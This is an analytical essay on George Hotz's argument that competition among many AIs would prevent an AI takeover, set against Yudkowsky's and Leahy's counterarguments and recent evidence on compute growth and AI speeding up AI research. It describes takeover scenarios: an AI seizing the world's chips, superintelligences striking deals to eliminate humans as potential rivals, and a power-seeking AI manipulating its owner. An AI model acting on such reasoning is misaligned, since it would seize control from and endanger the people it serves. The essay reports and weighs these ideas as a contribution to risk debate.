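# George Hotz's argument that many competing AIs would prevent an AI takeover

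## The 2023 debate and the argument Hotz made

George Hotz, an American hacker and engineer, argues that competition among many AIs will prevent an AI takeover. He expects that no AI will get far ahead of the others, and that they will have different goals and won't trust each other enough to combine against humanity. He defended this view in August 2023 in a 90-minute debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks) would by default kill everyone.

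Hotz first became known at 17 for finding a way to unlock the original iPhone, according to USENIX's *George Hotz*. By 2023 he had founded comma.ai, which works on self-driving cars, and tiny corp, which writes software for running neural networks on any hardware. Yudkowsky was once an evangelist for superintelligence but later changed his mind radically, as a writer recalls in Mindplex's *An extropian festival*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderated the debate. He had spent four hours with Yudkowsky that April looking for reasons why AI might not kill everyone, according to the episode description in Metacast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).

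The debate was streamed live on Twitter and YouTube. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) gives the video's date as 15 August. Patel mostly let the two men talk. Hotz led the discussion, raising one challenge after another to a position Yudkowsky had defended many times, and he usually changed the subject once Yudkowsky answered. As a result, he never laid out his own argument from start to finish. Readers have to piece it together from the debate, for which *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* provides timestamped notes, and from two other conversations Hotz had that summer. One was an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on 30 June according to Podchaser's *George Hotz* (2023). The other was a debate with Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture.

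### What Hotz granted and what he denied

Hotz began by accepting that recursive self-improvement is possible, meaning that AI can do the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better still. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a smart AI need not be kind. According to *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, he denied that an intelligence could go critical purely on a server farm and then kill everyone with diamond nanobots, the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's best-known scenario. He considered this an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence. Such a jump, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days or weeks through recursive self-improvement, is usually called FOOM or hard takeoff.

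Hotz conceded more in his debate with Leahy. Leahy argued that a chess program will prefer a queen to a pawn, although nobody told it to collect queens, because a queen keeps more options open, and that energy, money and staying alive do the same for most goals. Hotz first replied that the human hunger for power comes from billions of years of evolutionary struggle, which AIs have not gone through. He then withdrew the objection and said that a strong enough optimizer will seek power. He said GPT-style language models probably won't become such optimizers, but people are going to build systems that do. He also agreed that nobody can keep a stronger intelligence in a box. In June he had told Fridman that the idea of a machine turning on its creator was "sci-fi B movie garbage", so this was a shift, or at least a much more careful statement.

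Because of these concessions, Hotz cannot argue that AIs will be weak, indifferent to power, or nice by nature. His argument has to rely on other AIs and the people who run them to stop a dangerous AI.

When Fridman asked whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone, Hotz said yes, but maybe for a different reason. He then clarified that AI would destroy what people now call society, but the species would survive because killing all of it is extremely hard. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he thought the most likely route to ruin was people amusing themselves to death on machine-made video that nobody could look away from. He also expected the machines to fare worse than the survivors. A bird can reproduce in the wild, whereas a robot needs a chip factory and most of an industrial civilization behind it, and Hotz thought superintelligence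 would arrive long before machines with that kind of robustness. His argument therefore supports the claim that there will be no AI takeover, which is much narrower than the claim that there will be no disaster.

### The argument as a list of premises

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. No AI leaps far ahead of the rest. (Stated.)
2. There will be many AIs with different goals, and some of them will work for humans. (Stated.)
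3. Superintelligences cannot make binding deals with one another, so they will not unite against humans. (Stated.)
4. An AI that wants resources has easier targets than humans who fight back. (Stated.)
5. AIs that do not unite against humans will not destroy them singly either, or in passing while they fight each other. (Supplied.)
6. The balance lasts. (Supplied.)

Therefore no AI, and no group of AIs, takes over.

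If everything on the list holds, the result is a multipolar world, where several AIs, or groups with AIs, have comparable power and none can dominate the rest. Hotz fears a singleton, which is a single AI, company or government with decisive power over everyone else.

Hotz ruled out a sudden leap on engineering grounds. He told Leahy that a new algorithm might give its finder a tenfold advantage but not a millionfold one, since hardware and software have tended to improve at similar speeds. From running a company, he also estimated that it takes ten years to turn a discovery into a product at scale. He thought a tenfold advantage would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. Leahy replied that tenfold could be enough if it carried a system past some threshold. In his example, the advance makes it possible to run the equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann on one small computer.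 The owner buys a thousand such computers and sets the thousand von Neumanns to improving their own efficiency. If they manage another factor of ten, the owner has the equivalent of ten thousand. The conversation turned to government raids before Hotz addressed this argument.

Hotz used his own life to explain how many AIs would stop one another from taking over. He told Leahy that he seeks power too, but doesn't get it because people try to thwart him at every corner. Leahy said Hotz would succeed if he were a hundred times smarter, and Hotz replied that he would only if nobody else was. He said that an AI a hundred times smarter than today's, released into today's world, would break into all of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and take its processors. But it would get nothing if Azure already had a comparably strong AI proving its security protocols correct. Hotz's argument doesn't require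 the AIs to be good. He assumed they would be about as inconsistent as people are, and thought that a thousand inconsistent AIs pulling society in different directions could not agree on anything as definite as exterminating humanity.

The weakest premise Hotz stated is that some of these AIs will work for humans. He argued that there will be many AIs, but his only grounds for expecting any of them to be loyal were that people would own them and treat them well. Loyalty depends on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want, and Hotz made two statements about alignment that are hard to reconcile. At one point he told Leahy that it isn't a hard problem, because the AI is on your side if you own the computer and run the software. Later he said that he did not believe in AI alignment at all. Leahy asked whether Hotz, given money and time, could make LLaMA,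 the language model that Meta had released, impossible to trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said no, but called that unexploitability, a separate matter from whose side the model is on. The distinction is fair, since a chess program can play to win and still lose, but it offers little reassurance about an AI smarter than its owner. Hotz's plan for such an AI was to treat it as a friend and an equal, promise it freedom, and hope for the best. Leahy expected a power-seeking system to manipulate such an owner by default, however kind he was.

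Hotz and Yudkowsky returned repeatedly to the claim about binding deals. Hotz first challenged the idea that AIs would work together against humans about 28 minutes in, and by the 50-minute mark they were discussing the prisoner's dilemma. Near the end, Hotz called the subject the whole crux, meaning a point of disagreement that would change someone's conclusion if it went the other way. He meant the one-shot dilemma, which is played only once and in which each side does better by betraying, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Hotz holds that real AIs could never escape it, while Yudkowsky holds that superintelligences would have both the motive and the intelligence to do so. The most developed proposal for how they could is a program equilibrium, a stable outcome in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. As for easier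 targets, Hotz said that he would fight back alongside his own AI and other humans, and that an AI that wanted matter would start with Jupiter instead.

Hotz's argument needs premise 5, but he never argued for it. Premises 1 to 4 rule out one AI dominating everybody and all the AIs joining forces, and they give an AI some reason to look elsewhere first, but they don't make any AI care whether humans survive. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written by a viewer of the debate, points out that AIs that fail to cooperate with each other aren't necessarily friendly to humans. AIs at war with each other could still kill the humans caught between them. Leahy had made a similar point to Hotz in his own opening statement, predicting that superintelligences would fight or work with each other and simply ignore humans, who would become irrelevant, as horses did once people had other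 transport.

Less obviously, Hotz's argument also requires the balance among AIs to last, and one of his own remarks counts against that. He complained to Leahy that the world has become too stable, and that only about two and a half of its 190 or so nominally sovereign countries are really sovereign: the United States, China and perhaps Russia. If he is right, long competition among many human powers has left very few, and he would need a reason to expect competition among AIs to go differently.

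### Spreading the computers around

Hotz thinks people must act to maintain the balance among AIs. Leahy asked him to imagine that the two of them had discovered a dangerously powerful algorithm in a basement and that nobody else had it. Hotz agreed that this would be a real problem. He said they should immediately publish the algorithm on GitHub, the code-sharing site, because otherwise federal agents would come to the door and the worst people would end up with it. His premise that there will be many AIs is therefore partly a forecast and partly a political programme. It fails if governments or companies keep the strongest systems to themselves, and by his own account the danger then returns.

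Hotz explained his position to Leahy with a farm analogy. A man rules the chickens on his farm because he is smarter than they are, and men also rule cows, which are far bigger than chickens. Hotz said he feared a person or small group having a superintelligence when he did not, rather than living among superintelligences. In the Fridman interview, he argued that AI safety advocates would build the very thing they feared by insisting on one model under central control. "There's no way you end up paper clipped if everybody has an AI," he said, referring to the thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole world into paperclips.

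Hotz gave Fridman two reasons why giving everyone a dangerous technology would make people safer. First, good people outnumber bad ones, so a technology that goes to everyone goes mostly to good people, while one restricted to a chosen few may go to bad people, whom power tends to attract. Second, he thinks AI can defend against AI, whereas nuclear weapons cannot defend against nuclear weapons. If an intelligence agency sets a thousand bots on him, an AI on his own computer can spot the manipulation and filter it out, much as an ad blocker does. The first reason is weaker than he suggests, because a few bad actors can do a great deal of harm wherever attack is easier than defence. His argument therefore depends mostly on the second, and Hotz admitted to Leahy that nobody yet knows whether AI favours the attacker or the defender.

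Hotz told Fridman that he had started his company, tiny corp, to "make sure power stays decentralized". If the chipmaker Nvidia got ten times better than everyone else, he said, whoever could secure its chips would have a huge advantage, and a government might nationalize the company. Tiny corp planned to sell a computer that would run from a wall socket and be powerful enough for the largest open language model of the day, which had 65 billion parameters. Hotz's position on open models was less absolute than his slogans. He praised Meta for releasing LLaMA and wanted architectures and basic breakthroughs to be open. He accepted that a company may keep its model weights (the numbers that training produces) private as its product, but he objected to secrecy in the name of safety.

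Leahy had proposed a temporary ceiling on the total number of operations that go into training a model. Hotz rejected a fixed number and suggested that no organization, and above all no single training run, should use more than some fraction of all the computing power on Earth, perhaps 20 percent. He compared the danger to a 51 percent attack, in which someone who controls most of the computing power on some cryptocurrency networks can rewrite the record of who paid whom. He wanted nobody to have that kind of control over the world's computing power. Leahy thought the limit sensible if everyone had equally good software and defence could keep up with attack, but he doubted both conditions. He reckoned that more than a hundred actors already had enough hardware to break the world if they found the right program. Hotz replied that perhaps the law should force software into the open. As for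 defence, he said that if anyone could build a doomsday device from kitchen tools, humanity was dead whatever it did.

The 20 percent cap is hard to reconcile with Hotz's politics. It would work only if some body could count the chips, inspect the data centres and switch off offenders, which is a modest version of what Yudkowsky was asking for. About 16 minutes into their debate, Yudkowsky confirmed that he wanted international control over AI chips and would take whatever level of restriction he could get. Both men agreed that a central authority with that kind of power sounded terrifying, but Yudkowsky still wanted it. Hotz had told Leahy that only an unbelievable degree of tyranny could hold such an arrangement together, and that he would rather die than live under it. "I'll always take anarchy over tyranny," he had said to Fridman, because under anarchy you at least have a chance. He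 added that he could respect the view that nobody should have powerful AI, but not the view that only trusted authorities should.

Yudkowsky said that a large enough gap between machines and people would be sufficient for a takeover, however quickly or slowly it opened. He compared humans to planets, helpful AIs to moons, and other AIs to suns that would work together, and said that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. In his view, if none of the powerful minds steering the future wants humans alive and free, no arrangement of competition among them will produce that result, just as no arrangement of gears yields perpetual motion.

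## Could one AI race ahead of all the others?

Hotz's balance of power works only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength. In his Azure example, an attacker a thousand times stronger than the defending AI would get the processors, no matter how many other weak AIs there were. Hotz therefore has to show that no AI will get that far ahead. In the debate, he concentrated on FOOM, the fastest way this could happen.

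### Hotz's reasons against FOOM

Hotz thinks that intelligence doesn't remove the need to search. Anyone who wants a new drug, machine or program has to look through an enormous number of possible designs, nearly all of which fail. On his geohot blog, he compared this with cracking AES, a standard encryption method. He argued that since people accept that a superintelligence couldn't find an AES key, they should accept that many other searches will stay very hard for it too, such as finding a design for diamond nanobots that works on the first attempt. In the debate, Yudkowsky kept asking why nanobots should be so hard to find, and Hotz mostly repeated that they were.

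The comparison with AES is weak. Cryptographers built AES so that a nearly right key gives no hint of the right one, whereas a nearly right molecule or program often gives clues to a better one. Hotz has since found an example at his own company, tiny corp. He had always imagined that its software would include a powerful search for the fastest way to run a calculation on a graphics chip. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), he wrote that this search "was just an LLM", a large language model.

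He also argued that new science needs new data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from known examples and did not work the shapes out from quantum physics. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaFold had needed only existing data, and that an AI wouldn't have to solve quantum theory to kill everyone. Both men described AlphaFold correctly, but they disagreed about how much more an AI could learn from existing data, and one example can't settle that.

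Hotz's argument is stronger on hardware, which he builds for a living. He wrote in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) that making a chip takes three months and barely involves people, so faster minds would save little time. Delays like this would prevent an AI from building many more chips within days, but not from taking over existing ones.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique by an engineer who considers FOOM possible but unlikely, estimates how far such a seizure could take an AI. When it was written, the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, enough for about 10^26 operations a day. If training a human-level AI takes 10^26 operations, the top of the engineer's range, and the next level up takes ten times as many, training that next level would take about ten days with every chip on Earth. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Introducing the AI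 Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2026, which would cut the ten days to less than one. An AI would still need to seize all those chips and train across them efficiently, and the engineer considers that combination improbable. He adds that FOOM gets harder with each year it doesn't happen, because everyone else's AI has also improved.

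In their debate, Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed about how close the brain is to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information in an ordinary computer. Hotz holds that the brain is close to the limit because evolution strongly favoured efficiency, and that silicon is still 10 to 10,000 times less efficient. If he is right, machines can't become much more energy-efficient than people at thinking. Yudkowsky estimated that there was room to improve on the brain's efficiency by a factor of about a million.

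Hotz's own numbers give a result closer to Yudkowsky's. He credits humanity with 160,000 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is 10^21 operations per second), or about 2 × 10^16 operations per second for each of eight billion people. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so each operation uses about 10^-15 joules. The minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules, which is about 340,000 times less. However, one arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the possible efficiency gain falls to a factor of a few hundred. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* raises a similar objection that a millionfold reduction in energy would leave about one electronvolt for each signal at a synapse, which the critic thinks is too little for reliable conventional computing. Reversible computers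 could in theory use less energy, but nobody knows how to make practical ones.

Yudkowsky therefore probably overstated the practical room for improvement, but this does little to support Hotz's argument. The Landauer limit caps how much computing an AI can do per joule, but not how many joules it can use. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains.

### The arithmetic of 16 August 2023

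The day after the debate, Hotz gave figures for his prediction that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable". He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power and humanity had 160,000. Machine computing power would have to double about 16 times to close that 80,000-fold gap. The world was adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, a quarter of the existing stock, so he assumed that the stock would double every four years. At that rate, machines would catch up in about 65 years, in 2088.

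Four years is too long even on Hotz's own figures. He assumed that production would keep growing in proportion to the stock, and a stock that grows by a quarter every year doubles in about three years. Actual growth has been much faster than he assumed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates for Epoch AI that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026 come to 15 zettaflops. On Hotz's schedule, all the world's machines together would have reached only about 3 zettaflops. The two counts may measure operations somewhat differently, but that could hardly explain a fivefold difference.

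Starting from 15 zettaflops, AI chips need a little over 13 more doublings to match Hotz's figure for humanity. At seven months each, that takes until late 2033. Growth may already be slowing somewhat. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate, and doubling every nine months would move the date to early 2036. But chip counts understate what the chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. These growth rates shorten Hotz's 65 years to about a decade, though money or electricity may run out first.

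Yudkowsky accepted in the debate that people have far more total computing power than machines, but said the comparison was misleading because people are so bad at combining theirs. They had been discussing Kasparov versus the World, the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of players who voted on each move. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of humans could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, however long they practised.

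Hotz then argued that as machines take over the work, the economy will double about every two years. At its fastest, in the 1960s, the human population was doubling about every 35 years. Machines double every four years, so he said they reproduce about ten times faster. The world economy grows by 3 percent a year and doubles in about 23 years, and he concluded that it will speed up by the same factor. He said that "Doubling every day would be scary", but that every two years "sounds awesome".

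This step doesn't follow. The factor of ten compares computers with the number of people, but Hotz applied it to the growth of output. If machines did all the work and output rose in line with computing power, the economy would double every four years, as the machines do. To double every two, it would also need output per unit of computing power to double every four years, and he gave no reason to expect that. His method also gives alarming results with current figures. Machines that double every seven months reproduce 60 times faster than people did in the 1960s, so the economy should double in under five months, but growth has been nowhere near that fast. The calculation is a poor guide to the economy, and it reassured Hotz only because he assumed a slow rate for the machines. It also uses world totals, so it couldn't have shown that one AI won't pull ahead of the others.

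### Why Yudkowsky wouldn't argue about speed

Hotz came to the debate prepared to argue against FOOM happening within ten years. He treated Yudkowsky's case as a series of events that all had to happen, and when Yudkowsky declined to defend FOOM, Hotz concluded that the case had failed at that step. His conclusion was somewhat understandable, because the two had agreed that AI would not improve at a strictly hyperbolic rate, meaning one that would reach infinity by a fixed date. Yudkowsky had also said that he no longer talked about AIs rewriting their own source code, because people found the idea hard to believe and his argument no longer needed it.

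Yudkowsky never agreed that takeoff would be slow. He said that progress might be close to hyperbolic in effect, and he corrected Hotz each time Hotz announced that they had ruled out FOOM. Yudkowsky still expected FOOM but denied that it was a crux, because he thought a gap that opened slowly would be just as fatal. Hotz answered that speed matters because slow progress gives people time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said that progress wouldn't be that slow, and that he had seen the people working on alignment and they were not going to solve it.

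*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* says that the two men passed over FOOM too quickly and that they really disagreed about it. That seems right, because Hotz's argument depends much more on the answer. If he is wrong about FOOM, one AI leaves the rest behind and there is no balance of competing AIs, whereas Yudkowsky can give up FOOM and still predict that humans lose.

The two were also talking about different gaps, Yudkowsky about the one between AIs and humans and Hotz about the one between the best AI and its rivals. A dozen AIs could improve at the same pace for ten years and end up equally far beyond any human. Hotz's first premise would then be true, but what happened to people would depend entirely on how the AIs treated them and one another.

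### How fast AI has improved

Hotz also said in the August 2023 debate that there would be no superintelligence within ten years. Yudkowsky asked how he knew. Hotz admitted that such predictions are hard and pointed to one he had made in 2015, that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. He allowed that AIs might surpass humans at all tasks, including AI design and manipulation, within ten years, but said it wouldn't surprise him if that took fifty.

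Progress since then has been very fast. The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. It doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

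A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. This evidence supports a weaker form of Hotz's point that real work is messy and slow to give feedback.

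AI speeding up AI research would be better evidence for FOOM than AI completing long tasks, and there is now some evidence that this is happening. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

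The estimate led the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to move their predicted dates earlier. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than keep the best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down much. If the second AI arrived before 2028, it would be close to superintelligence more than five years before Hotz's deadline. His forecast hasn't failed yet, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2023.

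Even so, research at twice the normal speed is far from FOOM, a jump within days or weeks, and the forecasters' dates leave months between stages. However, in one of the models they consulted, superintelligence is about a year away if better software alone can drive the process. In that case, the three months it takes to make a chip would hardly matter.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Hotz's premise depends more on the gap between the best AI and the rest than on how fast the whole field advances. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka took each model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon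 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models had similar lags when they came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months on two other measures.

No closed model is clearly ahead at everything either. Hotz tests them on his own work. In November he found that OpenAI's Astra was the first to beat him at writing small blocks of code, and that a Google model was the first to beat him at programming graphics chips. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, directing a group of other models, built a server that ran better than one he could have written in the same time.

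So far, Hotz has been right that no public model leaves the others far behind. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in days stays the same. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a follower 93 days behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If AI research sped up until horizons doubled every month, a leader 93 days ahead could handle tasks about eight times as long as the follower's, which is close to the tenfold advantage that Hotz told Leahy the balance among AIs could withstand.

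Public models may also be the wrong ones to compare. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

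Computing power is spreading less evenly than Hotz wanted when he proposed to cap any one organisation's share. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The top labs do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share would double in about two and a half years.

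### What Hotz thinks now

Hotz's view had hardly changed by July 2026. On 11 July he wrote that there was "still no hard takeoff" and that "You cannot take over the world with tokens", the chunks of text that language models produce. The next day, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (2026), he offered to bet everything he had that the world would not change suddenly. He added that AI was happening mostly because of Moore's law and general progress in computing, not because of anything the leading labs did. If that were true, no lab could keep the benefits to itself for long. But Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is far too slow to explain computing capacity that doubles every seven months. Much of the growth comes from companies buying more chips, and the richest companies can buy the most.

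By 17 November Hotz was afraid, and in *My Empire of Dirt* (2026) he accused Anthropic of pursuing a singleton and wrote that it "may win". He explained that he had not believed in AI doom because he thought nobody capable of building such a thing would be stupid enough to try. He still didn't expect humanity to end, but he did expect a third world war, because other countries would not submit and takeoff would be too slow to prevent one. This balance of power is much grimmer than the one he described in 2023, in which well-defended computers would make an attack pointless.

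He went further in his post of 30 November. Earlier in the year he had thought current methods were about to level off, because models trained on mediocre data would stay mediocre. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he wrote. Progress had made him take AI safety "more seriously" and fear recursive self-improvement and a singleton more. He now worried that most software is so inefficient that a much better programmer could get far more out of existing hardware, a situation he called a "powder keg". His own argument about hardware doesn't rule this out, because an AI can rewrite software without waiting for a chip factory.

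Hotz still believes that matter and manufacturing limit any takeoff and that a decisive advantage is unlikely. He still prefers the risks of open competition to central control. He would support a pause in AI if it could happen by magic, but he fears that a real one would concentrate power. He no longer thinks progress will soon level off, and he no longer trusts capable people not to try for a singleton. In 2023 he argued on engineering grounds that nobody could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Now he puts the chance at "not 0" and writes, "I pray nobody gets the kind of decisive advantage" that would tempt its owner to wipe out the rest.

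## Would superintelligent AIs unite against humans?

Even if no AI gets far ahead of its rivals, several could still combine, as the suns do in Yudkowsky's comparison with planets and moons. Hotz asked why they would. Humans fight wars against each other, so he saw no reason for a war involving AIs to be between humans and machines.

### Why Yudkowsky expects a deal

Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart minds would coordinate to avoid fighting each other, unless the fight would end in extermination. Fighting wastes resources. Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same 100 units of something, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting gets each AI 40 on average. Splitting the 100 units peacefully gets each 50, so both prefer the split if they can foresee this.

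Each side's share depends on how likely it is to win a fight. If one AI would win three times out of four, fighting is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival, so a split of 70 to 30 is better for both. A side that would almost certainly lose can demand almost nothing, and Yudkowsky expects humans to be in that position. He also thinks people couldn't follow the negotiations or hold a superintelligence to its word. When Hotz said that getting rid of humans wouldn't be his first thought as a superintelligence, Yudkowsky answered that it would be the first move, because humans can build other superintelligences. This is his best answer to why the sides would be humans and machines, since AIs that want very different things could still all want to prevent new rivals.

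Human wars waste resources too, but people still fight them, often because the two sides disagree about who would win or because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain. Greater intelligence should help with the disagreement, but Hotz's argument is about the lack of trust. Yudkowsky also has to assume that none of the AIs making the deal wants humans to survive. An AI that had a tenth of the power and cared about people could use its share to protect them.

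### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Hotz thinks that any deal between superintelligences would fail because each would gain by breaking it. His model is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A common version gives players A and B these scores, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by betraying and only 3 by cooperating. If B betrays, A gets 1 point by betraying and nothing by cooperating. A therefore does better by betraying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both betray and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

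On his geohot blog the next day, Hotz wrote that he was 99 percent sure that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not escape this result. He knew that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had shown that cooperation is possible between "modal agents", simple programs defined in formal logic. But he couldn't see how practical AIs would prove such things about each other. He thought the crux was whether AIs will be more like formal systems or "inscrutable weight matrices", and he expected the second, probably forever.

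Yudkowsky co-wrote the work on modal agents with five others, but he didn't mention it when the debate reached this point.

### How two programs can trust each other

The exception depends on programs that can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program checks whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperates if it is, and betrays otherwise. Two copies get 3 points each, but adding a single comment to one copy makes them betray each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, which seems more flexible, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

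*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) solved this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates. Otherwise, it betrays its opponent. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it, so no opponent can exploit it.

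Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. To see why, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, B the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and □ mean "there is a proof that".

1. By the way the programs work, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if both statements have proofs, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
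4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a suitable formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can prove step 3, so it can prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also studies a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will betray it. Although this program sounds friendlier than FairBot, two copies of it betray each other, because Löb's theorem lets each prove that the other will betray it.

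*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that a pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching programs. If one player switches to a program that betrays, the remaining FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and betrays too, so the player who switched gets 1 point instead of 3.

The original proof ignored limits on computing time, but Hotz's claim specifically included them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended the proof to programs that search only for proofs below a fixed length. If the limit is high enough, two such FairBots still cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider whether such FairBots would cooperate, and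 that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that a program can try likely proofs first, and would finish in a fraction of a second if it started with the right one. They left making this work on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they expected that someone could do it. They also showed that if each program needs only a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least 95 percent, both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

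### Hotz's objections

*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that games between readable programs are a natural model for AI agents that do business with each other. Hotz had several reasons to think the model doesn't fit real AIs.

Hotz is right that nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to prove things formally about an opponent's program, unless the programs use a specially designed language. He recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. But an AI can submit a short, easily checked program to negotiate for it, while remaining inscrutable itself. AIs dealing with FairBot have a reason to do this, because FairBot betrays any program too complicated for it to analyse.

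Programs can also cooperate without proofs. Glass discusses Caspar Oesterheld's work on programs that simulate each other, as do Critch and colleagues. Such a program cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

Hotz also wrote that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is hand over his source code. Using a separate negotiating program reduces the risk of exposing secrets too, since the program needn't contain any, and the programs could meet in a sealed system that reveals only the outcome. The open models that Hotz favours would also be easier for rivals to read, since an AI can study their public weights or run a copy.

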